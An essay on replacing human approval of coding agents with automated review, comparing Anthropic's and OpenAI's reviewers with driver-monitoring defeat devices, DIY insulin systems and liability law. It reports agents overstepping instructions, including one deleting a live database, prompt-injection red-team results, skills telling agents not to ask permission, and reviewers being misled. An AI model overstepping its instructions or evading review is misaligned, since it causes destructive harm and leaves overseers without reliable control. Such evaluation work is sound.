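Anthropic compared flagged sessions and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those under manual approval and 2.4% of those under automated review. A model graded the harm from 0 to 10, and "serious" meant 7 or more, such as deleting rows from a live database. The comparison is limited because users chose their own settings and because Anthropic doesn't give the share of all sessions that its systems flagged.

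That share could reverse the result. If the systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automated ones, serious harm occurred in at least 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 automated ones. But more work may get done in a session under automated review, and comparing sessions would then understate the advantage of automated review.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier in a two-week pilot with Anthropic. It inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, gave Anthropic a set of the successful ones, and retested after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

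Anthropic had seen some of those attacks and could prepare for them. The set that Apollo kept back is a better test. On that set, the classifier now caught about half of the attacks it had missed before, but missed about 2% of those it had caught. If its original miss rate on that set was also 12%, its new one would be about 8%. The improvement therefore seems to carry over to attacks Anthropic had not seen. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so neither miss rate predicts how often the classifier fails in ordinary work.

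In an earlier Anthropic test that was closer to ordinary work, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but was wrong about what the user had agreed to.

Customers' experience is harder to interpret. The software company Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May included a block. Anthropic treats this as evidence that the classifier is catching harmful actions, which may be right, but false alarms could produce the same figure. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, as it did among Anthropic's employees, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one block.

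### OpenAI's version for Codex

OpenAI released its equivalent, Auto-review, in April 2026. It depends more heavily on the sandbox. A separate agent reviews a request only when Codex would otherwise have to ask the user, usually because an action would cross the sandbox's boundary. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, routine actions inside the sandbox get no review. Claude Code users can have either the sandbox or automated review without the other.

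Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, users would have received 720 prompts. They received three instead, which is few enough for even the most easily tired reviewer in Turan's model.

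The two safeguards are worth combining because they fail in different ways. Suppose an agent attempts 100 dangerous actions, a sandbox contains the harm from 80 of them, and a reviewer misses 11% of whatever it checks:

| Safeguard | Dangerous actions that do harm |
|---|---|
| Neither | 100 |
| Automated review alone | 11 |
| Sandbox alone | 20 |
| Both | About 2 |

The figure of 80 is invented, and the last row assumes that the reviewer does as well on the 20 remaining actions as on the rest. It may do worse, because those actions need to leave the sandbox and there is often a plausible reason for that.

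In OpenAI's own tests of Auto-review, the reviewer denied 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. It also denied 99.3% of prompt injections across three kinds of attack. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions for the agent in material such as a web page. Across all the kinds of attack OpenAI tried, including deletion and tampering, the reviewer denied 90.2%, though the researchers thought most of the additional misses were not serious.

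To check that the reviewer didn't obstruct ordinary work, OpenAI looked at requests its staff had approved and found that the reviewer approved 99.1% of them. Agreement with staff approvals is a weak standard for safety because, as the same article warns, people approve commands they don't understand. Trębacz and colleagues also report that testers misled the reviewer, and that it doesn't protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

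Anthropic commissioned the only direct comparison. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each on both products, with and without automated review:

| Product | Attacks that succeeded without review | With automated review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, latest Claude models | 0.09% | 0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Claude Code did better, but the table is weak evidence of which company has the better reviewer. The Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own, so their reviewer had few attacks left to stop, while OpenAI's reviewer cut successful attacks by about 70%. The test also left out the safeguards in each company's own browser tools, and OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review. Because the test had only 72 different scenarios, a score of zero doesn't rule out attacks that would work in a few scenarios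 out of 100.

The programmer Simon Willison accepted that automated review is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results (Simon Willison's Weblog, 2026). This is reasonable because each company designed, arranged or paid for the tests of its own product.

### People who automated their own insulin

People with type 1 diabetes replaced a human check long before the makers of coding agents did, at first without the device manufacturers' involvement. They need to take insulin, but too much can cause a coma or death. Many wore a sensor that measured their blood glucose and a pump that delivered insulin, but the two devices didn't communicate, so the wearer had to read the sensor and adjust the pump.

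*The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* dates the do-it-yourself movement to 2013, when patients and their families began working together online under the slogan "We Are Not Waiting". Dana Lewis, who has type 1 diabetes, and her partner developed an algorithm that linked a sensor to an older pump, and they published the code in 2015, according to The Hospitalist (2022). Another system, Loop, is an iPhone app that predicts the user's glucose and adjusts the pump's background insulin. Users still enter what they eat, but they no longer have to make every small correction. In *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop*, Lum, Bailey and colleagues (2021) estimated from orders for a required part that up to 9,000 people were using Loop by early 2020.

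These users had removed a human decision from devices sold for manual use. A driver who puts a weight on the steering wheel also removes human supervision, but the weight does nothing to replace it, whereas the algorithm takes over the wearer's job. Another difference is that the wearer bears most of the danger.

In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned patients against unauthorised devices and combinations of devices. Its main argument was that nobody had properly evaluated the risks of using the parts together, and it warned that a wrong reading or dose could kill. It cited one report of a patient who needed medical attention for an insulin overdose while using an unauthorised dosing system with an illegally marketed sensor. One report can't show how often such overdoses happened, or whether they were more common than among people who chose every dose themselves.

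### From a warning to an approved app

The CREATE trial in New Zealand, reported in *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (Burnside, Lewis and colleagues, 2022), supplied some of the missing evidence. The researchers randomly assigned 97 patients aged 7 to 70, giving 44 an open-source system that adjusted their insulin automatically and 53 a pump and a sensor without automation. They measured how much of the time each patient's glucose stayed within the target range.

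Over 24 weeks, the automated group's time in range rose from 61.2% to 71.2%, while the other group's fell from 57.7% to 54.5%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, or more than three hours a day. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low blood sugar.

The benefit is well established for these patients, but the safety result is less certain. Forty-four people used the system for 24 weeks, which is only about 20 years of use in total. If the true rate were five severe episodes per 100 years of use, a trial of this size would still have more than a one-in-three chance of recording no episodes. The trial also used a modified version of the software with a pump not yet on the market, and patients who assemble a system alone at home may make mistakes that trial participants didn't.

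Lum and colleagues followed 558 new users in the United States who had set up their own Loop automated insulin delivery systems. The share of time their glucose was in range rose from 66% to 76% at night and from 67% to 72% by day, which fits the idea that automation helps most when the human is asleep. Reported episodes of severe low glucose fell by about 90%. Part of that fall may not be real, because the researchers reviewed the episodes reported during the study but relied on participants' memories for earlier ones. The study also had no comparison group.

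Tidepool, a nonprofit founded by the father of a child with diabetes, set out to turn Loop into an authorised product. It applied to the FDA in December 2020 and received clearance for Tidepool Loop on 23 January 2023. *A European regulatory pathway for Tidepool loop* (Downey, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2023) explains that the FDA had begun to review the sensor, the pump and the controlling software separately, so Tidepool could seek clearance for an app without making a pump. A commercial controller from Tandem had already gone through a fuller review, which let Tidepool argue that its app was substantially equivalent to that controller.

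Tidepool also needed clinical evidence, which came from the observational study of Loop users, the people the FDA had warned. According to Innolitics, the main analysis covered only 175 of the 1,127 people enrolled, partly because it required them to have stayed within Tidepool Loop's stricter limits at least 90% of the time. This requirement made the evidence relevant to the product under review, but the analysis can't show how safe Loop was for people who went beyond those limits.

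Patients couldn't use the app immediately after it was cleared, because no pump on the market was authorised to work with it. The twiist pump system, which uses Tidepool's software, received clearance in 2024, according to Medical Device Network, and went on sale in the United States in July 2025.

The regulator's warning alone would have left patients to choose between manual control and an unauthorised system. Anthropic gave programmers a similar third choice, automated review, much faster but with weaker evidence. CREATE randomly assigned people to manual or automatic control and measured the effects on their health. Anthropic reports no equivalent trial of automated review. A large company could run one by randomly assigning its programmers to manual approval or automated review for a few months, then comparing the damage in each group.

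### Does a safer mode invite riskier use?

People who feel protected may take more risks, a response known as risk compensation. If automated review encourages programmers to give agents longer and more dangerous jobs, some of its benefit disappears.

Automated review mode is partly meant for longer jobs. *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck's (2026) report for Anthropic, says Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. An engineer at Nuro often runs three or four sessions at once, and left one agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. According to Anthropic's documentation, the mode also nudges the agent to continue without asking clarifying questions, so users lose some chances to correct a misunderstanding.

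The better a user was supervising before, the less extra risk it takes to cancel the benefit of automated review. At the catch rates in Anthropic's experiment, a user like the human testers could let an agent attempt almost eight times as many dangerous commands before ending up worse off. For a user who was in bypass mode before, the limit is about nine times as many. A careful reviewer who catches 90% would be worse off even with no increase, because automated review would let slightly more through.

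Users may not have reached those limits even though the gap between interruptions grew ninefold, because removing the prompts from a two-hour job lengthens the gaps without adding any work. Completed pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes to a program, are a better guide to the amount of work, and Anthropic reports that business users of automated review complete about 25% more of them. That is far below an eightfold increase, but it doesn't measure whether the jobs also became more dangerous.

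Some users become more careful when more is at stake. The Nuro engineer goes back to manual approval when an agent reviews a colleague's work. An engineer at Gusto who works on live systems switches to checking each command by hand, and told Vorwerck, "Ultimately, you’re still responsible for what happens." But Anthropic interviewed these people for an article promoting the feature, and was unlikely to include a customer who had grown reckless.

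Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems by hand, even though its own testers missed most dangerous commands. Reading a few important commands closely is a different task from clicking through hundreds of routine ones, and the classifier can keep checking the rest.

The advice only helps if the user knows in advance that the stakes are high. Jer Crane's agent at PocketOS was doing a routine job in a test environment, so he would have had no reason to switch to manual approval. A standing rule is more reliable than remembering to switch. Claude Code lets users list commands that it must never run, or that always require a prompt, even under automated review.

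Willison prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. Such a limit would have stopped the deletion at PocketOS without anyone having to review it, if the token the agent found could only manage web addresses. Crane believed that it was limited in this way.

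## How the law divides fault between user and developer

A user who removes supervision can commit a crime even if nobody gets hurt. In China, a man surnamed Wang had fitted his car with a defeat device that imitated a hand gripping the steering wheel. After drinking, he switched on the car's assisted driving, moved to the passenger seat and fell asleep. The car stopped near his destination and blocked the road, where passers-by found him and called the police.

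A court in Zhejiang province convicted Wang of dangerous driving, according to AFP's *China top court says drivers responsible despite autonomous technology* (2026). He received one month and 15 days in detention and a fine of 4,000 yuan, about $580, according to Xinhua's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026). On 13 February 2026, the Supreme People's Court made this a guiding case, which lower courts are to consult when deciding similar ones.

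The court found that Wang was still the driver, even though he was not in the driver's seat, because an assisted driving system "cannot replace the driver as the primary driving subject". The person who turns the system on is still performing the driving task and has to keep the car safe. Wang did not pass that duty to anyone else by moving to another seat and fooling the monitoring.

The defeat device may have made little difference to the punishment. Huanqiu's *事发深夜,男子酒后开“智驾”回家醉倒红绿灯前,路人狂拍车窗,大声呼喊无果后报警……法院判了* describes a later case in Wuhan, in which another man surnamed Wang passed out drunk behind the wheel with a Level 2 system on. The article mentions no defeat device, and he received nearly the same sentence, a month and a half in detention and a 3,000 yuan fine. Both men were drunk, so neither case shows what punishment a sober driver would face for fitting such a device.

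According to Xinhua, the court said that a driver like Wang bears "full legal responsibility". In a criminal case, this means that the driver cannot use the system as an excuse. The ruling does not settle whether the carmaker would owe damages if the car had hit someone and the victim had sued, or the legal position of people who sell defeat devices. *辅助驾驶,车主不能免责!最高法首发指导性案例* (魏, 2026), a People's Daily account, summarises the other four guiding cases published that day, which concerned drugged driving, a driver who fled a crash, blood tests, and people who tricked someone into driving drunk.

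### Two cases about missing guards

A developer sued in America over an injury can try two defences against the claim that its product was unsafe. The misuse defence is that someone used the product in a way its maker could not reasonably have foreseen. The alteration defence is that someone changed a safe product after the sale, and that the change caused the injury. In New York, a maker can use the alteration defence even if it foresaw that someone would alter a safety device.

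That rule comes from *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980). A plastic moulding machine seriously injured a worker's hand after his employer had cut a hole in its safety gate. The worker won at trial, but New York's highest court dismissed his claims against the manufacturer. In a later decision of the same court, *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc*, Judge Abdus-Salaam (2014) explained that the accident could not have happened with the gate intact, and that the worker had not shown any defect in the gate's design. A manufacturer has to sell a safe product, but it does not have to make one that is "impossible to abuse".

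The manufacturer in *Robinson* knew exactly what the employer was doing to the gate, but it was not liable for the design because the employer had deliberately bypassed the safeguard.

The same court limited this protection in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998). Luis Liriano, 17, had worked in a grocery store's meat department for a week when he lost his right hand and lower forearm in a meat grinder whose guard the store had removed. Hobart had sold the grinder in 1961 with the guard attached but no warning against removing it. The company later learned that many buyers were taking the guards off, and in 1962 it began putting warnings on its grinders.

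The trial judge had dismissed Liriano's claim about the design. The question was whether he could still sue over the missing warning, and the court ruled that such a claim can succeed even when the alteration defence blocks a design claim. Its opinion, which Open Casebook's *Products Liability* reprints, gives two main reasons. A warning costs far less than a design nobody can tamper with, and the manufacturer is in the best position to learn how buyers alter its products. (What a developer owes after it learns this is a later subject.)

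*Liriano* gives little legal help to people who remove their own safeguards. The court said a missing warning may not be the legal cause of an injury if the injured person already knew the danger or helped to remove an obvious safety device. A driver who fits a weight to the steering wheel would struggle to argue that the carmaker should have warned against it. A programmer who installs a skill without knowing that it tells the agent not to ask for approval is closer to Liriano's position, because someone else removed the safeguard.

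In 1999 a federal appeals court upheld Liriano's verdict. It reasoned that even people who know a meat grinder is dangerous may not know that a guard exists and that they can ask for one. Bowbeer and Killoran (1999) criticised the decision in their paper *Liriano v. Hobart Corp*. They pointed out that Liriano could not read English, that an earlier warning label had already come off the machine, and that the guard had been riveted on for more than 30 years before the store removed it. Bowbeer was a lawyer for the manufacturer 3M, so she had a professional interest in limiting such claims.

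It is reasonable to doubt whether a warning would have helped, since the court let the jury assume it would have. A developer can satisfy a duty to warn without changing users' behaviour much, as the widespread use of Claude Code's bypass mode suggests.

### When the maker supplies the off switch

*Robinson* protects a manufacturer from liability when a customer defeats a safeguard that was meant to stay in place. Under an exception in *Liriano*, someone injured after a safety feature is removed may recover damages from the manufacturer if it purposely built the product to work without that feature.

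New York courts have drawn this line in slightly different places. *Rios v Rockwell International Corp* (Cetient) held that taking off a press guard designed for easy removal during maintenance was not a material alteration. *Darsan v Guncalito Corp* (New York Appellate Division, 1989) held that a removable guard on a meat grinder did not by itself rule out the alteration defence. Part of the disagreement may come from the difference between a guard that comes off for cleaning and a machine meant to run without one. *Birriel v F.L. Smithe Machine Co., Inc* (New York Courts) describes the exception as covering products built to "permit or encourage" use without the safety feature.

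Bypass mode fits that description well, because Anthropic built the setting and documents how to use it. A programmer who selects it therefore has not altered the product. If a New York court treated the agent like a machine, Anthropic would have to defend the design instead of relying on *Robinson*. Anthropic could argue that bypass mode is useful inside a container, and that the company tells people to use the mode only there. A plaintiff could reply that Anthropic should have made the mode work only inside a container.

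A weight on a steering wheel or a doll's head in front of a camera is more like the hole in the gate in *Robinson*. Neither changes the car itself, but the driver is consciously bypassing a safety feature, which the court objected to in that case. New York courts applied the same rule in a 2020 case about a mixer-grinder that someone had rewired to bypass its interlock.

The carmaker would still have to show that its monitoring was reasonably safe when it sold the car. A plaintiff could point to the seat sensor that Tesla did not use for Autopilot.

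The *Hoover* case shows how such an argument can succeed. A farmer took the plastic shield off a machine for digging post holes after the shield had repeatedly hit the ground and broken. He later lent the machine to a friend, whose 16-year-old stepdaughter lost an arm in it. The companies that sold the machine relied on *Robinson*, but the court let the jury decide whether the shield had been badly designed. According to Abdus-Salaam, the shield had already stopped protecting anyone, so the farmer had not circumvented a working safeguard.

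A programmer might likewise argue that permission prompts may already have failed as a safeguard before anyone switched them off, if approval fatigue had set in. The developer could answer that a prompt, unlike a broken shield, still protects a person who reads it. That answer is weaker if the developer's own data show that hardly anyone reads the prompts.

Other states have different rules, and California's matter most because many AI companies are based there. In a 1978 case about a high-lift loader, California's supreme court held that a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use, or if its design caused the injury and the maker fails to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers. Under the second test, a developer that lets users turn off human supervision might have to prove that offering this option was worth the risk.

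### Dividing the damages

Under comparative fault, a jury can blame both the user and the developer. It assigns each a percentage of the fault, which determines that party's share of the damages.

Suppose a driver with a defeat device falls asleep and the car hits a pedestrian, whose losses come to $1 million. The jury finds the driver 80% at fault and the carmaker 20%, because the monitoring was too easy to fool. If the driver were the injured person, with the same losses and the same percentages, the result would depend on the state. Some states only reduce the award by the injured person's share of the fault, while many others give nothing to a person who was mostly to blame:

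| Injured person | Driver's share | Carmaker's share |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | $800,000 | $200,000 |
| Driver, where fault only reduces the award | Bears $800,000 of the loss | $200,000 |
| Driver, where being mostly at fault bars the claim | Bears the whole loss | Nothing |

A defendant sometimes has to pay more than its share of the damages. If the driver has no money, some states let the pedestrian collect the full $1 million from the carmaker, which must then try to recover $800,000 from the driver. A victim therefore has good reason to sue the developer even when the user was mostly at fault.

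Juries have no formula for dividing fault. In *Hoover* the jury awarded about $8.8 million. It assigned 30% of the fault to the farmer who had removed the shield, 67% to the companies that made, distributed and sold the machine, and 3% to the girl's stepfather, who was operating it. In *Liriano* the first jury assigned 5% to Hobart and 95% to the store. A second jury then found Liriano one-third responsible for his own injury. If the first split applies to the remaining two-thirds, Hobart's share of the total fault was about 3%.

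Someone had removed a guard in both cases, but the companies' share of the fault was about 20 times as large in *Hoover*. The main legal difference was that the *Hoover* jury found the machine's design defective, whereas Hobart had only failed to warn. Judge Smith, dissenting in *Hoover*, called the split "soak-the-rich fact-finding" and thought nobody would blame the designer more than the farmer if both were equally rich. His criticism of the farmer is fair, because a replacement shield cost $40 and took at most half an hour to fit. But there was also evidence that the makers knew the shield could hit the ground and never tested what would happen.

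A jury can divide fault for a crash in a partly automated car in the same way, as one did in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act sets duties that apply before anyone is hurt, and regulators can fine companies that break them. Under the Act, the company that puts an AI system on the market is the "provider", and an organisation that uses one in its work is the "deployer". Most of the relevant duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those used for recruitment or biometric identification.

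The Act's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse covers both human behaviour and interaction with other systems. A provider of a high-risk system must assess the risks of such misuse as well as those of intended use. Article 14 also requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The design must let them understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it, and must help them stay aware of their tendency to trust it too much. A provider that knows reviewers approve nearly everything without reading it would struggle to show that its system meets this standard.

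Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other features. Nobody may act on a match until two qualified people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national lawmakers who consider the rule disproportionate can exempt the police from it. A second reviewer may catch a careless reviewer's mistake, but a resemblance between two people can mislead both reviewers, as it misled witnesses in the wrongful arrests.

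Deployers have their own duties under Article 26. They must use the system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer that gave a reviewer more decisions than anyone could read would probably break this rule, even if the reviewer signed every one.

A deployer can also become the legal provider of a system, with all the provider's duties. Under Article 25, this happens if the deployer changes the purpose of a system that is not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a company might have a general-purpose agent rank job applicants. Turning off permission prompts while the agent fixes an online shop would not make the company a provider, because it changes neither the agent's purpose nor its level of risk under the Act.

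A deployer of a system that is already high-risk also becomes its provider if it makes a "substantial modification", which includes a change that the original provider did not plan for and that affects compliance with the Act's requirements. Disabling a required human review step could well qualify. If the provider had planned for and assessed that option, the deployer would have a good argument that it had not modified the system, much as a New York plaintiff can argue that taking off a guard designed to be removable did not modify the machine.

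*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, requires a company that loses its status as provider in this way to still help the new provider, for instance by disclosing known limitations and failure modes. The company is exempt if it clearly stated that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. The regulation did not change Articles 14 or 26.

The amended Act goes much further than *Robinson* in holding developers responsible for what users do to safeguards, but only for non-consensual sexual images of real people and child sexual abuse material. It bans systems that foreseeably generate either, unless they have adequate safeguards. The regulation's preamble says these safeguards should take account of users' foreseeable attempts to get around them. Under *Robinson*, by contrast, a manufacturer in New York with a sound design can use the user's deliberate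 circumvention as a defence.

Most of the duties described above don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products such as machinery or medical devices that fall under certain EU safety laws. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain the rules on oversight, deployers and changed purposes.

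Even then, the Act will do little about the two main examples of missing supervision. Cars fall mostly under separate vehicle rules, such as Regulation 171, and ordinary software development is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

### Who pays when a coding agent destroys data

Product liability law mainly covers injuries and property damage. When a company loses a database, the loss is usually financial, and American courts generally leave purely financial losses to contract law. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and some lost data, but not data used for professional purposes. A programmer's claim against the maker of a coding agent therefore depends heavily on the terms of service.

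Those terms tend to put the risk on the user. OpenAI's 2025 terms for individuals required users to evaluate the output, with human review as appropriate, before using it. They also capped the company's liability at the greater of $100 or the fees paid in the previous 12 months. For someone who had paid $20 a month for a year, the cap would be $240. Companies revise such terms often, and consumer law can override parts of them. Still, the developer is unlikely to pay if a user switches off approval prompts and loses a database. Anthropic's security documentation also puts responsibility on the user.

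A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. When an agent deleted PocketOS's live database, the car rental companies that lost their bookings had no say in which agent PocketOS used or how it was set up. They could first seek compensation from PocketOS, with which they had a contract. PocketOS might then reply that the agent had acted on its own, against instructions.

Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, presents the law as a way to ensure that someone is accountable when AI causes harm.

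California's law bars only the argument that the AI alone was to blame. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. Mondaq's *California eliminates the autonomous AI defense* therefore describes the ban as narrow. If PocketOS's customers sued in California, PocketOS could point to the hosting company's access tokens and backups, and the agent's developer could point to any supervision that PocketOS had switched off.

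Courts will still have to distinguish between two similar defenses. A developer may not argue that the agent acted autonomously, but it may argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. Each published incident like the one at PocketOS weakens the second defense.

No reported court decision appears to deal with a loss that a coding agent caused in bypass mode. That is only weak evidence that nobody has made such a claim, since companies often settle disputes privately or take them to arbitration. A programmer who knowingly chose the mode on a computer with access to live data will probably have a weak case against the developer. The case will be stronger if the programmer's employer set up the mode, or if the agent loaded someone else's instruction not to ask for permission.

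## What changes once the developer knows

The more a developer knows about missing supervision, the more it can do about it, and the harder it becomes to leave all the responsibility with the user. A carmaker that has never heard of anyone hanging a weight on a steering wheel can do little except test its own design, but one whose software detects an empty driver's seat at 70 mph can act within seconds.

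### Four levels of knowledge

| What the developer knows | Example | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse is foreseeable | Drivers will dislike frequent reminders | Design for it and test with ordinary users before the sale |
| People have reported misuse | A regulator writes about a defeat device | Investigate, warn users, update the software |
| Misuse shows in its aggregate data | Many sessions start without permission prompts | Measure the harm, change the default, publish the figures |
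| Misuse is visible in one session now | The seat sensor detects nobody | Alert the user, stop safely, withhold the feature |

A report shows that something happened, but it takes aggregate data to show how often. Those data don't identify who is in danger at the moment. A live session shows who is in danger and when, but the software may react to thousands of such sessions without anyone at the company counting them.

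A live signal also gives the developer a suspicion rather than knowledge, since most alarms may be false when missing supervision is rare.

American courts and regulators have dealt mostly with misuse that a developer could foresee or had heard about. They treat aggregate data mainly as evidence that a developer knew of a danger, and they have few rules about what a developer must do during one user's session.

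The developer may have an ethical duty to do more. The case for acting is stronger when the harm is worse, prevention is cheaper, and more of the danger falls on people who never agreed to it. When misuse is only foreseeable, acting means finding out before the sale how people will behave. Once reports arrive, the developer may be the only party that has seen them all, so it has a reason to tell others, including rivals whose sensors have the same weakness. It also has a reason to share aggregate data, which outsiders usually cannot collect. And if a developer can detect that a driver is asleep and can safely wake them with a louder alarm, it would need a very good excuse for not sounding it.

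When a programmer removes supervision on a scratch project, only the programmer stands to lose anything, so the AI system's developer can know about it and still reasonably choose not to intervene.

### When abuse counts as a defect

US carmakers must recall vehicles with a safety defect, and they sometimes argue that the owners caused the problem. When wheels broke on its pickup trucks from the early 1960s, General Motors blamed owners who overloaded the trucks, for instance with heavy camper bodies.

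In *United States v. General Motors* (1975), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that a vehicle has a defect if a significant number of failures occur in normal operation, including failures from owner abuse that the manufacturer should reasonably have expected. The government did not have to show that each owner had treated the vehicle properly. A manufacturer could defend itself by proving that the failures came from abuse it could not have foreseen.

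In New York, *Robinson* can still protect a manufacturer that foresaw the alteration, but that rule concerns who pays an injured person, while *General Motors* concerns whether a carmaker has to fix its vehicles. A regulator can reasonably demand a repair without first settling who is to blame.

In September 2016, NHTSA applied the same idea to automated driving in an enforcement bulletin. The agency said a system may pose an unreasonable risk if it lets drivers hand over control but does not adequately allow for foreseeable moments when a distracted driver has to take it back. The bulletin is guidance, not a binding regulation, but it showed carmakers how the agency intended to interpret the law.

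This approach fits inattention easily but deliberate removal less well, because a driver who mounts a plastic head in front of a camera goes beyond the ordinary abuse that the court had in mind. But what counts as foreseeable changes with experience. In 2018, NHTSA ordered the seller of the Autopilot Buddy, a steering-wheel weight, to stop selling it. After that, no carmaker could plausibly claim that it couldn't foresee drivers putting weights on the wheel.

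### Warnings after the sale

In *Liriano*, the meat grinder case, New York's highest court accepted that a manufacturer may have to warn people about a danger it discovers after the sale.

Other states differ, but many courts look to a 1998 restatement of the law by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under it, a seller should warn after the sale if a reasonable seller would do so, which depends on whether:

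- the seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk
- it can identify the people to warn, and they are probably unaware of the risk
- it can get a warning to them, and they can act on it
- the risk is great enough to justify the trouble of warning them.

The words "should know" matter, because a seller cannot escape the duty simply by ignoring its mail.

A duty to warn usually does little when users remove supervision deliberately, because they already know what they are doing. Someone who buys a defeat device knows what it is for. People in nearby cars do not know about it, but a carmaker has no way to warn them, and they could do little with the warning. The duty is more useful for users who lost supervision without noticing, such as programmers who installed a skill that tells the agent not to ask.

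The same restatement generally requires a seller to recall a product only if a regulator orders it or the seller has already volunteered to do so. That rule made sense for a grinder bolted to a shop counter, because a warning letter cost far less than a repair. A carmaker or software company that can update every copy overnight may find the repair nearly as cheap as the letter. If courts keep treating warnings and repairs differently for such products, they will require only a warning from developers who could have provided a fix for about the same price.

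### What NHTSA is investigating now

NHTSA's current investigation of Tesla's FSD (EA26002) concerns alerts in poor visibility, not sleeping drivers. In March 2026 the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the last phase before it closes a case or seeks a recall. Electrek reports that the agency has identified nine incidents in poor visibility, including one death and one injury, and that Tesla has conceded its software fix would have prevented only three of them.

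Tesla knows from reported crashes that its fix does not remove all of the danger, so it can no longer treat what remains as hypothetical. The nine incidents among 3.2 million cars do not establish a crash rate or show how many drivers were paying attention.

The investigation bears on supervision indirectly. An alert about fog helps only if someone is there to respond, so if NHTSA concludes that earlier alerts would solve the problem, it will be assuming an attentive driver. But the agency could order better alerts without deciding anything about plastic heads or drivers who nap.

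### The crash on Card Sound Road

The best-documented American case about what a developer knew is *Benavides v. Tesla*. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S with Autopilot on, in the dark, along Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot limited its cruise control to 45 mph on roads like this one, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. Sixty-six seconds before the crash, the display showed a message that the cruise control would not brake.

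McGee then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

McGee told the emergency operator, "I was looking down." He later acknowledged that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, which is about 11 seconds at 62 mph. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it gave no audible warning and did not brake, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). The two sides disputed how much of Autopilot was still working while his foot was on the accelerator.

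McGee had no defeat device. He was inattentive, and he partly misunderstood what the car would do. He knew he was responsible for stopping at stop signs, but he testified that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

In the three months he had owned the car, its monitoring system had recorded 23 "strikeouts", in which it turned off Autopilot because he was not paying attention. Many came less than ten minutes apart. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and continued with Autopilot on. On his last drive, he had already had one strikeout, and one more chime would have triggered a second.

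The 23 strikeouts put this case at the fourth level, where misuse is visible in one user's sessions. A count in a log doesn't mean an employee has read it, but nobody had to, because the software was already counting warnings in order to lock the driver out. Tesla could have programmed the lockout to continue after a shift into Park, or to last longer for a driver who triggered it repeatedly.

### What the plaintiffs said was wrong with the car

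Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla over the car's design and its warnings. Their experts described three main defects:

- Autopilot worked on roads it was not designed for. The manual restricted its automated steering to highways and limited-access roads, but the car did not enforce this.
- The monitoring did not keep drivers attentive.
- The car should have warned McGee or braked when it detected the obstacles.

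One of the experts, Alan Moore, thought Tesla should have disabled the automated steering for a week after three forced disengagements. Another, Mary Cummings, testified that the suspensions Tesla introduced with its 2023 recall would "probably" have kept McGee from using Autopilot that day.

A one-week suspension might not have prevented the crash. McGee averaged one strikeout about every four days. If he had kept up that pace whenever Autopilot was available, he would have used it for about 12 days, lost it for seven, and then repeated the cycle, so it would have been unavailable on roughly 37% of days. To make the crash unlikely, the suspension would have had to change his habits or get longer each time. Both experts conceded that he could have dropped his phone even without Autopilot.

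### What Tesla knew and what it told buyers

In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed two of the plaintiffs' four claims and let the design and warning claims go to trial. She also let the jury consider punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate the victim. Florida allows these damages only with clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. A carmaker must have shown a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter.

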